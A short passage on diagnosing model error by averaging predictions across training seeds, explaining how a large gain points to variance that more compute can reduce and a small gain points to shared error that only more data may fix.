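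Another test is to average the predictions of models trained with different seeds, which needs no new training if the experiment already includes several seeds per setting. If the averaged predictions have a much lower loss than a typical single model, much of the remaining error is variance, and extra compute can still reduce it. If averaging barely helps and larger, well-regularised models don't help either, the models share most of their error, and probably only more data will reduce it.
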